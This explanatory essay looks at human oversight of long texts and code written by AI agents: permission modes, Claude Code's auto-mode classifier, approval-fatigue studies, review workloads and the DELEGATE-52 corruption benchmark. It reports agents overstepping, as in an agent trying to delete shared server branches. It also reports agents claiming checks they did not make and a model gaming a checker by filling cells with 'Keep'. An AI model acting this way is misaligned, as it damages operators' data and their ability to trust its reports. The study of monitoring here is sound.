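# Human review of long texts written by unsupervised AI agents

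## How an agent writes a long text, and where a person can check it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a step, such as a web search or a change to a file, has other software carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next step, until it has finished its task. Agents now write and edit reports, research papers and software this way, many without asking anyone to approve individual changes. The operator is the person who sets the agent's task and can stop or correct it. In human review, the operator or a colleague reads and checks the result.

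Some human review used to happen during the writing itself, because nobody could produce 15,000 words without reading them at least once. An operator can now have an agent write that much without reading any of it, so somebody has to decide where a person will check the text.

### The loop

The industry uses the word "agent" loosely. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, while in an agent the model chooses the order and the tools. This suits research, where nobody can predict which sources will turn up, but it also lets errors compound because each step builds on the results of earlier ones.

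*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the operator's request. The model responds with either a message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from the operator can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The agent's turn ends when the model responds with a message and no tool request.

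That closing message is often a single line in which the agent reports that it has added the file. Bolin points out that the main product is frequently the set of files the agent wrote or changed along the way, so an operator who reads only the message has not seen the work itself. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a session grows too long, Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter stand-in. Part of that stand-in is encrypted, so the operator cannot check whether it still contains the exact wording of a quotation found hours earlier.

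### From brief to release

Suppose a city government wants a 15,000-word report on heat pumps in rented flats. The operator writes a brief that specifies the question, the readers, the length and the kinds of source to use. The agent can do everything after that unattended.

The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that plans a report before researching it. Several planning agents each search briefly and propose an outline. Another agent merges the proposals, a critic looks for omissions and a reviser fills them. In one recorded run, on portfolio management, the merged plan had 19 subsections but lacked an important line of work on learning portfolio weights directly from data. The critic caught this, and the reviser added the topic before research began. The plan is then fixed, so omissions the critic misses tend to remain, and the finished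 report still lacked two topics that the benchmark required. Planning also affected the results more than editing did. Reducing the planning stage to one planner and one reviser lowered the average score on two benchmarks from 63.9 to 59.6, while removing the editing stage lowered it by only 0.6 points.

Next the agent gathers sources. In *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate agent does this. It saves each web page it uses in one folder and writes notes in another, and every statement in the notes points to a saved page. A second agent then writes the report from the notes, without access to the web. A person who doubts a sentence in the report can trace it to a note and then to the saved page. The log is also useful to a checker. In the paper's example, the agent twice recorded that it could not open official documents it needed.

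Agents usually draft a report section by section. When Zhu and colleagues had their agent write the whole report in one pass instead, its quality score dropped from 52.8 to 47.6. Systems differ in how much of the rest of the report each section's writer receives. In *AgentDisCo* (2026), a single writer drafts the chapters in order and receives all the earlier ones as input. The LongCat system drafts its sections in parallel, and each writer receives the plan but none of the other sections. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) gives the writer the end of the previous section, for a smooth transition, and instructs it to attend only to its own section's requirements. Sections can contradict each other more easily when their writers see less of the rest of the report.

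The agent also decides when a section is finished. Zhu and colleagues have it go through a checklist and mark the section complete once it passes. The list includes whether every claim carries a citation and whether the citations have the right format. It does not include whether the cited page supports the claim, and on an automatic test of exactly that, the system scored 76 percent with one model and 60 percent with another. (Part of the lower score came from the model's habit of piling several citations at the end of a paragraph.)

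The agent then edits the draft repeatedly. In the LongCat system, an editing agent reads the assembled draft and decides which section should keep each piece of repeated material, and other agents rewrite the sections to match. The team acknowledges that editing can drop useful details. A smaller error of the same kind occurred in the portfolio report, where an editor shortened one passage and referred the reader to "S1.5" for the rest, but the finished report has no heading with that number. Finally, a person or the agent itself publishes, files or delivers the text.

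### Permission modes

How much of this the operator sees depends on the permission mode. This setting determines which actions need an approval prompt, in which the agent asks the operator to allow a single action before taking it. The modes in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, are typical.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Reading files and other steps that change nothing | A prompt before most file edits, commands and network requests |
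| Accept file edits | Also edits inside the working folder, and common file commands such as moving and deleting | Prompts for other commands; the edits only afterwards |
| Automatic checking | Edits inside the working folder; most other actions once a second model has passed them | Few prompts, and a notice when the second model blocks something |
| No checks | Nearly everything | Hardly any prompts; the finished files |

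A separate planning mode normally blocks edits until the operator approves a plan. Claude Code now starts in automatic checking mode by default when a person opens a terminal session.

In theory, the first row is the most thorough. But twenty sections, each written once and revised four times, make 100 file changes, not counting searches. People who face a long run of mostly harmless requests stop reading them closely. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and built the automatic mode partly in response.

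The second model checks for dangerous actions, such as deleting shared data or sending out a password. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder skip this check because the operator can review them later. When the model does examine an action, it receives the operator's messages and the agent's tool requests but not the pages the agent has fetched, so it cannot compare a quotation with its source. A false sentence saved to the project folder passes in every mode except the first, where it passes if the operator approves it.

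### What goes wrong in the text

Seven kinds of failure recur in unreviewed text. The heat pump report could contain all of them.

- An invented source is a cited work, page, case or quotation that does not exist: the report cites a journal article on tenants' heating bills that no journal ever printed.
- An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not bear out the claim: the report makes a statement about tenants and cites a survey that covered only homeowners.
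- An altered quotation changes words inside the quotation marks: the original had "may reduce costs" and the report prints "will reduce costs".
- A wrong figure differs from the one in the source: an installation price of 8,400 euros becomes 4,800.
- Silent corruption is the loss or alteration of correct content during an edit, with no sign that it happened: while shortening a chapter, the agent deletes the clause that limited a finding to buildings put up after 1990.
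- A contradiction between sections leaves two incompatible statements standing: chapter 3 counts 12,000 flats and chapter 7 budgets for 15,000.
- A false statement of checking is a claim by the agent to have verified something it did not verify: the closing message reports that the agent opened every source, while the log has no request for nine of them.

A citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to spot than an invented one, because a search for the title finds the source. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts cited claims by whether the source supports them, contradicts them or offers too little evidence either way, and counts only supported claims as faithful.

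Chen and colleagues also measured something close to silent corruption. They gave five research agents, built on 2025 models, feedback on their own reports and asked for revisions. The agents made more than 90 percent of the requested changes, but they also damaged between 16 and 28 percent of the content that the earlier version had covered properly, depending on the agent. Much of the damage was to content the feedback hadn't mentioned, so an operator who checks only the requested changes would miss it.

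### Where a person can look

A review point is a fixed stage at which a person examines something before work continues. There are five from the brief to publication, and an audit after publication is a sixth.

The brief and plan are short, so a person who knows the field can quickly see that a topic is missing. Checking them catches omissions and misunderstandings of the task but none of the seven failures above, because the agent has not written any sentences yet. Once the agent has collected its sources, a person can open them, confirm that they exist and consider what the agent failed to find. The operator sees each edit as a diff, which shows exactly what the edit added, removed or altered. A diff is the best tool for catching silent corruption. It is much weaker at catching a wrong figure, because it shows that 8,400 became 4,800 but not which number is in the source.

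Once the agent finishes a section, a person can read it with the sources open and check each quotation, figure and citation. If the agent revises the section after the person approves it, the section is unreviewed again.

That is one reason for a release check just before the text goes out. This is also the first time every section is in its final form, so a person can now rule out contradictions between them. The operator needs a way to make the agent wait for this check. In Claude Code's automatic mode, an instruction in the conversation, such as not to publish before the operator has read the text, blocks the action. But the model that checks the agent's actions looks up the instruction in the conversation each time, and the instruction may be gone if the software has condensed the conversation. Anthropic advises using a fixed rule in the settings for anything that has to hold.

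An audit after publication can use the same methods on a sample of claims, and readers often do one without being asked. It can lead to a correction or a withdrawal, but too late for people who have already acted on the text.

### Attention, and the operator's four roles

A check at any of these points works only if the reviewer notices the errors. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when trained British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that meant a German submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, describes how Norman Mackworth tested this in the laboratory with a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments have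 found the same decline. Often the observers can still see the signals as well as before, but they have become slower to report them because they have learned that signals are rare. Experiments with more complex displays gave mixed results, and reading a report differs from watching a radar screen, so the half-hour figure should not be applied to text. The effect of rarity probably does apply, so a reviewer who has found forty citations in good order is likely to check the forty-first less carefully.

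Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events needing a response. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students with only their instruments missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could err and that the instruments never did. Over all 100 events, the group with the aid still did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, which is why it is hard to persuade people out of the bias. In a second experiment, neither adding a second crew member nor printing the word "Verify"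 beside each instruction made a difference. Teaching people about the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

These findings affect the four roles an operator can have in different ways. An approver decides on each action before the agent takes it, and is most exposed to approval fatigue. A monitor lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong, which is the radar observer's job. A reviewer examines finished work at a review point, and has to resist automation bias above all, because fluent text with a citation after every sentence looks as though someone has already checked it. The fourth role is the person answerable for the text, who signs, files or publishes it and bears the consequences if it is wrong. One operator may hold all four roles, or may hold only the last and not have read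 any of the text.

Being accountable may make people more attentive, though the evidence is thin. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights with automation failures and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. The instruction had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots to begin with. When describing their decisions afterwards, some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared on their displays. A reviewer's sincere recollection of checking a source therefore deserves some of the same caution as an agent's.

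## Claude Code and the move from approving edits to watching results

When Claude Code was new, its operator approved nearly everything the agent did. Now a second model approves most actions, and the operator reviews a plan beforehand, the finished work afterwards, or neither. Anthropic has published figures on how people behaved before and after the change, including a direct measurement of approval fatigue, though the company has an interest in promoting its product.

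### From a prompt for every edit to almost none

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced the new mode in March 2026, describes the old default as deliberately conservative. The agent asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the computer, such as to run a program or delete a file). Developers couldn't leave a long task running unattended, because the agent would soon stop and wait for an answer. Some chose the alternative, a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which turned the checks off.

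Auto mode falls between the two, with automatic checking by a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier. In March the mode was a preview that Team subscribers had to switch on. Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) in August, and Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that the change took effect on the Pro, Max and Team plans on the 14th. Enterprise customers kept the old default a little longer, but by 28 September, when Aleinikov published *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026), a new version had made auto mode the default on every plan. Operators can still choose manual approval, which remains the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

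Anthropic then extended the change beyond programming, announcing on 22 October that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It had already switched auto mode on in Claude Science, which runs code and calls outside services for researchers. This extension matters more to people who write than the August change did. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that since mid-September a person can hand Claude a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation from any conversation, without choosing a special mode for long tasks.

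### How the classifier decides

Every action the agent proposes goes through steps in a fixed order, described in Anthropic's documentation. The first step that applies determines what happens to the action.

1. The operator's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or demand a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because a program can do almost anything.
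2. Reading, and editing files in the working folder, go ahead without the classifier. Protected files are an exception.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, requests to websites and edits outside the folder.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.

For the heat pump report, saving chapter 3 stops at step 2. Uploading the finished report to the city's website would reach step 3.

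The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its operator wanted, adding the second stage raised the share the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

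Whether the classifier should block an action depends largely on what the operator has authorised. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the record before the classifier sees it, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. In one incident, an Anthropic employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete the shared copies on the server. The classifier is meant to block this, because the employee may have meant only local copies. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken an earlier remark for permission. Under the current rules, an operator's permission to overwrite shared history counts only if the message names the branch.

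After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the operator for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the operator approves the action. In March, the software ended unattended runs at this point because nobody was there to respond, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Manual approval therefore returns only when the agent repeatedly tries actions the classifier blocks. An agent that keeps writing inside its own folder can run for hours without triggering it.

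### Why approvals and interruptions can both become more common

Many people had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5 percent for new users.

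The two trends are compatible because a user who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run can object only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if the total number of objections stayed the same. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, and suggests that experienced users also develop a better sense of when to step in.

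That is plausible, but the data are also consistent with other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The default settings at the time also made newcomers more likely to approve actions manually. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such people may have differed from casual users from the start.

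An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17 percent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users did not interrupt in roughly nine turns out of ten, and they may have been watching and satisfied with the work, or not watching.

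The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these pauses an important form of oversight. Auto mode now somewhat discourages them by nudging the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the operator's request calls for them.

In a caution relevant to reports, Anthropic says software is unusually easy to supervise from a distance because people can run it, test it and compare versions before release. The company expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower or to look different where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it.

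### Approval fatigue, measured

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August it reported 97 percent. These high rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve.

Anthropic compares this rate with the 39 percent of plans that users reject when the agent presents them for approval. People seem to read plans, but the two rates measure different things. A user who answers "no" to a plan stays in planning mode and tells the agent what to change, so many of these rejections may be requests for another draft.

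By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had avoided some prompts by writing a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the answer. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published totals yield this breakdown:

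| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

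Anthropic commissioned the study, which favoured one of its features, and published it in the announcement of that feature. The testers worked on code that was not theirs, in an environment built for the study. They had nothing of their own to lose, and they knew less than a regular developer would about which commands belonged in the project. Both differences probably lowered their score. The decline is also hard to interpret because each tester met only one dangerous command. It compares people who met the command early with people who met it late, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

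The classifier's 89 percent comes from commands that were obviously dangerous. It did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases from March, where the agent was trying to help and overstepped. Anthropic drew some of those cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action at the prompt, so people do catch such things in their own work. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The gap in the experiment is so wide that the setting probably doesn't explain all of it, but 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how a developer performs on a familiar project.

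The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. These sessions had been flagged by the company's safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the result for all sessions depends on how often each kind gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged one manual session in 100 and three auto mode sessions in 100. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would no longer look safer. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have worked differently from those who didn't. The comparison is consistent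 with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Harmful actions and false sentences

All of these figures concern harmful actions, and none measures whether a person or a machine noticed a false statement. The classifier does not check for false statements, and a wrong price saved in the working folder is allowed through at step 2. If the agent later asks to publish the report, the classifier checks whether the operator authorised publication and whether the text reveals anything confidential, but not whether the price is correct.

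When Anthropic lets edits through for later review, it relies on version control, software that keeps every past state of a file. That is reasonable for a programmer. But someone who has asked an app for a report may have no diff to look at, or may not be used to looking at one, and can easily miss silent corruption.

OpenAI's Codex is more cautious by default, but not about editing text. It works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it may read and edit files and run local commands, and it asks before going beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, those requests go to the user by default. Since April 2026, users have been able to send them to a second agent instead, an option called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons for this option as Anthropic does, including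 reviewer fatigue. In the paper's illustration from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The second agent reviews the other 720 and denies seven, and only three end with a question to the user.

A Codex user who keeps the default therefore still approves or rejects actions that a Claude Code user now leaves to the classifier. Neither user is asked to approve text the agent writes in its own folder.

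### Reviewing plans and finished work

Without approval prompts, an operator can focus on the plan and the finished work. Claude Code makes it easy to skip everything in between, because an operator can approve a plan and choose to have the agent carry it out in auto mode in the same answer. The next thing a programmer looks at is often a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared body of code. The changes are displayed as a diff, which somebody can review before merging them into the main version.

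Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how this works at three of Anthropic's customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at ten in the evening. It ran until five and had three pull requests ready by morning. Zhou usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed, but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work on Zhou's behalf. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, still verifies each action by hand when the agent touches live systems. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three still personally approve the actions that are hardest to undo or that reach someone else. Anthropic chose these customers for its own blog, so they may be more careful than most.

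The classifier only partly protects this later review. It blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and from approving its own. In March it also blocked the agent from sending changes straight to the main version of the code, which bypasses the pull request. The current default rules allow that unless the team has protected its main version, so a team that wants a person to review every change before it goes in has to set up that requirement itself.

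Even where the requirement exists, finished work arrives faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in April 2026, and by then it attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

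The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This pattern looks a lot like the one with permission prompts, although a reviewer may read carefully before approving without comment.

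Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more casually than other code, though. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were as likely to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more human comments. This suggests that the cause was the amount of work. The data come from one enthusiastic company with no limits on its AI spending, and they end before auto mode became a default anywhere. Auto mode could add to the load, since Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it ship about 25 percent more pull requests.

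Studies of public projects are less consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub, the main site for shared code, and found no recorded review for 61 percent. Most of the rest had only AI reviewers, and a human took part in about 16 percent of the total. Many of these projects review few pull requests of any kind. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a human took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' and 31 percent of the people's.

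About a quarter of humans' comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on people's work. Many of the remaining comments said only "done" or "thanks".

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests. It found that more than half of those by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for those by people. But for 40 percent of the agents' pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent its task, compared with 21.5 percent for human work. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

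The same question comes up when an operator is the only person to read a report before it goes out. The operator did not write the sentences, so they can read them with some distance, but they will probably miss a misunderstanding in the brief.

Other measures conflict too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review, but He and colleagues found no difference in rounds. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. The studies cover different projects and count different things. They also don't show how closely anyone read the code, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026)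 notes that they reveal little about how individual reviewers judge an AI-written change.

The thinner review had no visible effect on quality at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss slower damage. Even this limited evidence would be hard to get for a report. Developers often undo a change because a test fails or a customer complains, but a wrong installation price in a report causes no error message and can stay there until a reader checks it against the source.

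## What repeated unreviewed editing does to a document

When an agent revises a report, it may change a correct price to a wrong one. In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures how much such revisions damage documents. They had 19 language models edit documents from 52 fields of work, 20 edits in a row, with nobody checking in between. By the end, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of about 25 percent of the content.

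### The round trip

Grading an edit usually requires an expert to write out the correct result. That would have been very expensive for DELEGATE-52, which has 2,125 editing tasks in formats ranging from crystallography files to music notation, so Laban and colleagues instead paired every edit with an instruction that reverses it.

One of the documents is an accounting ledger. The model is first told to split it into one file per expense category, then told in a new session to merge the files back into a single ledger. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the original can be used to check it. If the model copies an $84 train ticket as $48 while writing the travel file, the merged ledger will also have $48, because nothing in the second session contains the right amount.

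A program then splits both ledgers into entries, compares them and scores their similarity from 0 to 100 percent. It ignores harmless differences such as extra spaces. Each of the 52 fields has its own program, and the researchers tested the programs by deleting parts of documents. If 4 of 40 entries are missing, for example, the score must be 90 percent or lower.

A full run chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, with the model always working on its own previous output. The edits for each document come from a set of five to ten. The documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words.

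Under this method, a model that returned every file unchanged would score 100 percent. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified about 94 percent as at least partly attempted. About 17 percent were only partial attempts, and because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse, the scores may be slightly too high. A clumsy split that merges back perfectly also gets full marks, because the score measures how much of the content survived, not the quality of the edits.

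### How much the models lost

The average loss across all 19 models was about 50 percent. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, puts the loss for strong models at 19 to 34 percent. The researchers considered the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ready for unattended work of this kind in only 11 of the 52 fields.

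Python code was the exception, with an average loss of under 1 percent. The researchers suggest that models do best in fields where developers can check results automatically during training, as they can with code by running it. Models also did better on repetitive, structured files than on prose. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3 percent on science and engineering files and 89.9 percent on everyday documents such as calendars. The statistical effect of prose was modest, but it still matters for anyone delegating a report.

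Newer models did much better than older ones. Over 20 edits, the November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 14.7 percent of the content, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5 percent.

### A few large failures

Most of the loss came in large drops, even though the best result in the test was close to the 82 percent or so that would remain after 20 edits if each one lost 1 percent of the document. Laban and colleagues found that round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points made up 81 to 97 percent of the total loss, depending on the model. In other rounds the document often came back almost intact. The stronger models made small slips about as often as the weaker ones, but their large drops came later and less often.

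At least one large failure occurred in 38.1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs. Large failures accounted for an average loss of 19.2 points across all its runs, including those without any, so the runs that had one must have lost about 50 points to them (19.2 divided by 0.381). An operator who gives this model 20 edits should therefore expect little damage about six times in ten and a great deal otherwise, rather than a loss of about a fifth of the document's content every time.

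If every edit has the same chance *p* of causing a large failure, the chance of getting through 20 edits without one is (1 − *p*)²⁰. In the test, 38.1 percent of runs had a large failure, so (1 − *p*)²⁰ is 0.619 and *p* is about 2.4 percent, or one edit in 42.

The rate of large failures was higher at first. After ten edits, 26.6 percent of runs had already had one, or 3.0 percent per edit. Over the next ten edits, the rate among the remaining runs was 1.7 percent per edit. It probably fell because the documents that were hardest for the model had mostly failed by then, and because some runs were repeating earlier edits from the eleventh edit on. Repeating an edit does less damage than making a new one. When the researchers had GPT 5.4 repeat a single round trip ten times, it kept about 87 percent of the content, compared with 67 percent when it rotated through different edits on the same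 documents. The early rate is therefore a better guide to work in which every edit is new.

Revising each of the heat pump report's twenty sections four times would mean 80 revisions. At a failure rate of 1.7 percent per edit, the chance of at least one large failure would be 74 percent, and at 3.0 percent it would be 91 percent. These figures probably overstate the risk, because most revisions of a single section are simpler than the edits in the test and current models are probably better. Even so, a failure rate that looks negligible for one edit may be significant over the whole job.

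The kind of damage also changed as models improved. In the weakest models, missing content accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss. In Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, it accounted for only 22 to 27 percent, and the rest was content that was still in the document but wrong. A reader may notice that a document has become shorter, but a ledger with the right number of entries and some wrong amounts looks fine. The score overstates silent corruption because the researchers' categories of failure also include files with broken syntax and reverse edits that the model skipped, many of which an operator would notice on opening the file. The published figures don't show how large the overstatement is.

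Splitting, merging and sorting content into categories were riskier than local edits, such as changing a name throughout a document, though the correlations were weak (all below 0.1, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and come from GPT 5.2 alone. To split a ledger, a model has to decide where each entry belongs, and it often writes every entry out again where a person would cut and paste. An agent that gathers repeated passages from several chapters into one, as the LongCat system does, is also making this riskier kind of edit. Combining several operations in one edit had a clearer effect. GPT 5.2 averaged 94.0 percent on edits that needed one operation and 82.6 percent on those that needed five.

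### Length, distractor files and tools

The researchers also varied the conditions. These are the results for GPT 5.4, as the percentage of content that survived:

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

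The last two rows come from a separate experiment on five kinds of list-like document, such as playlists and spreadsheets, so they can be compared with each other but not with the rows above. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. A 15,000-word report is about twice as long as the longest of these documents. An agent that loads only one section at a time may avoid some of the effect of length.

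Distractor files are documents on a related subject that the model doesn't need for the task. A folder of saved web pages contains many of them. They made almost no difference at first but had lowered GPT 5.4's score by about six points by the twentieth edit, so a short trial would have missed nearly all of the harm.

All four models tested with tools did worse than they did without them, by 3 to 9 points after 20 edits. In the standard test, the model received the document and wrote out a new version in full. In the version with tools, it worked as a simple agent that could read, write and delete files and run Python code.

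### Criticism, and tests of newer models

Programmers quickly questioned that result. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison wrote that frequent users already know not to pass long content through a model repeatedly. He called a tool that reads a whole file and another that writes a whole file "just round-tripping with an extra step".

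This objection is partly right. The test agent lacked a tool, common in coding agents, for replacing one passage without changing the rest of the file. But it could run Python, and a short program can split a ledger without retyping the amounts. GPT 5.4 used code in about 45 percent of its runs and wrote files out directly in about half. The objection is strongest for local edits, where a replacement tool would save the model from rewriting most of the text. It is weaker for reorganising a document, because the agent would still have to choose a safe way to move the content.

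Microsoft similarly concedes in its note that the benchmark is a stress test and that the simple agent does not represent commercial products. It adds that products can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such products, and the note contains no figures for how much these measures help.

A checking step can also do damage. *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, a paper from November 2026, tested a component called Jev that takes over certain decisions from the main model, such as whether its output is acceptable. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, Jev's check raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60 to 66 percent, but lowered the rate for all five other models. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 88 to 81 percent. In one task where some cells were supposed to stay empty, Jev rejected the correct output, and GPT-6.1 Sol responded by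 filling those cells with the word "Keep".

Danjou, in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, draws a different lesson from the 25 percent. Danjou argues that programmers solved this problem for human colleagues twenty years ago, with linters (programs that flag suspicious code) and automatic tests that run on every change, and that they should apply the same checks to AI. The argument is good for code and anything else with a strict format, but a linter can't detect that a report now gives the wrong price for a heat pump. These checks are also most developed for programming, and Python was the field where models lost less than 1 percent anyway.

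The larger limitation is that the models in DELEGATE-52 date from November 2024 to March 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken all of them. Scores rose fast within the GPT family, so a model from late 2026 would probably lose less. It is uncertain how much less, because the tests that include newer models measure other things.

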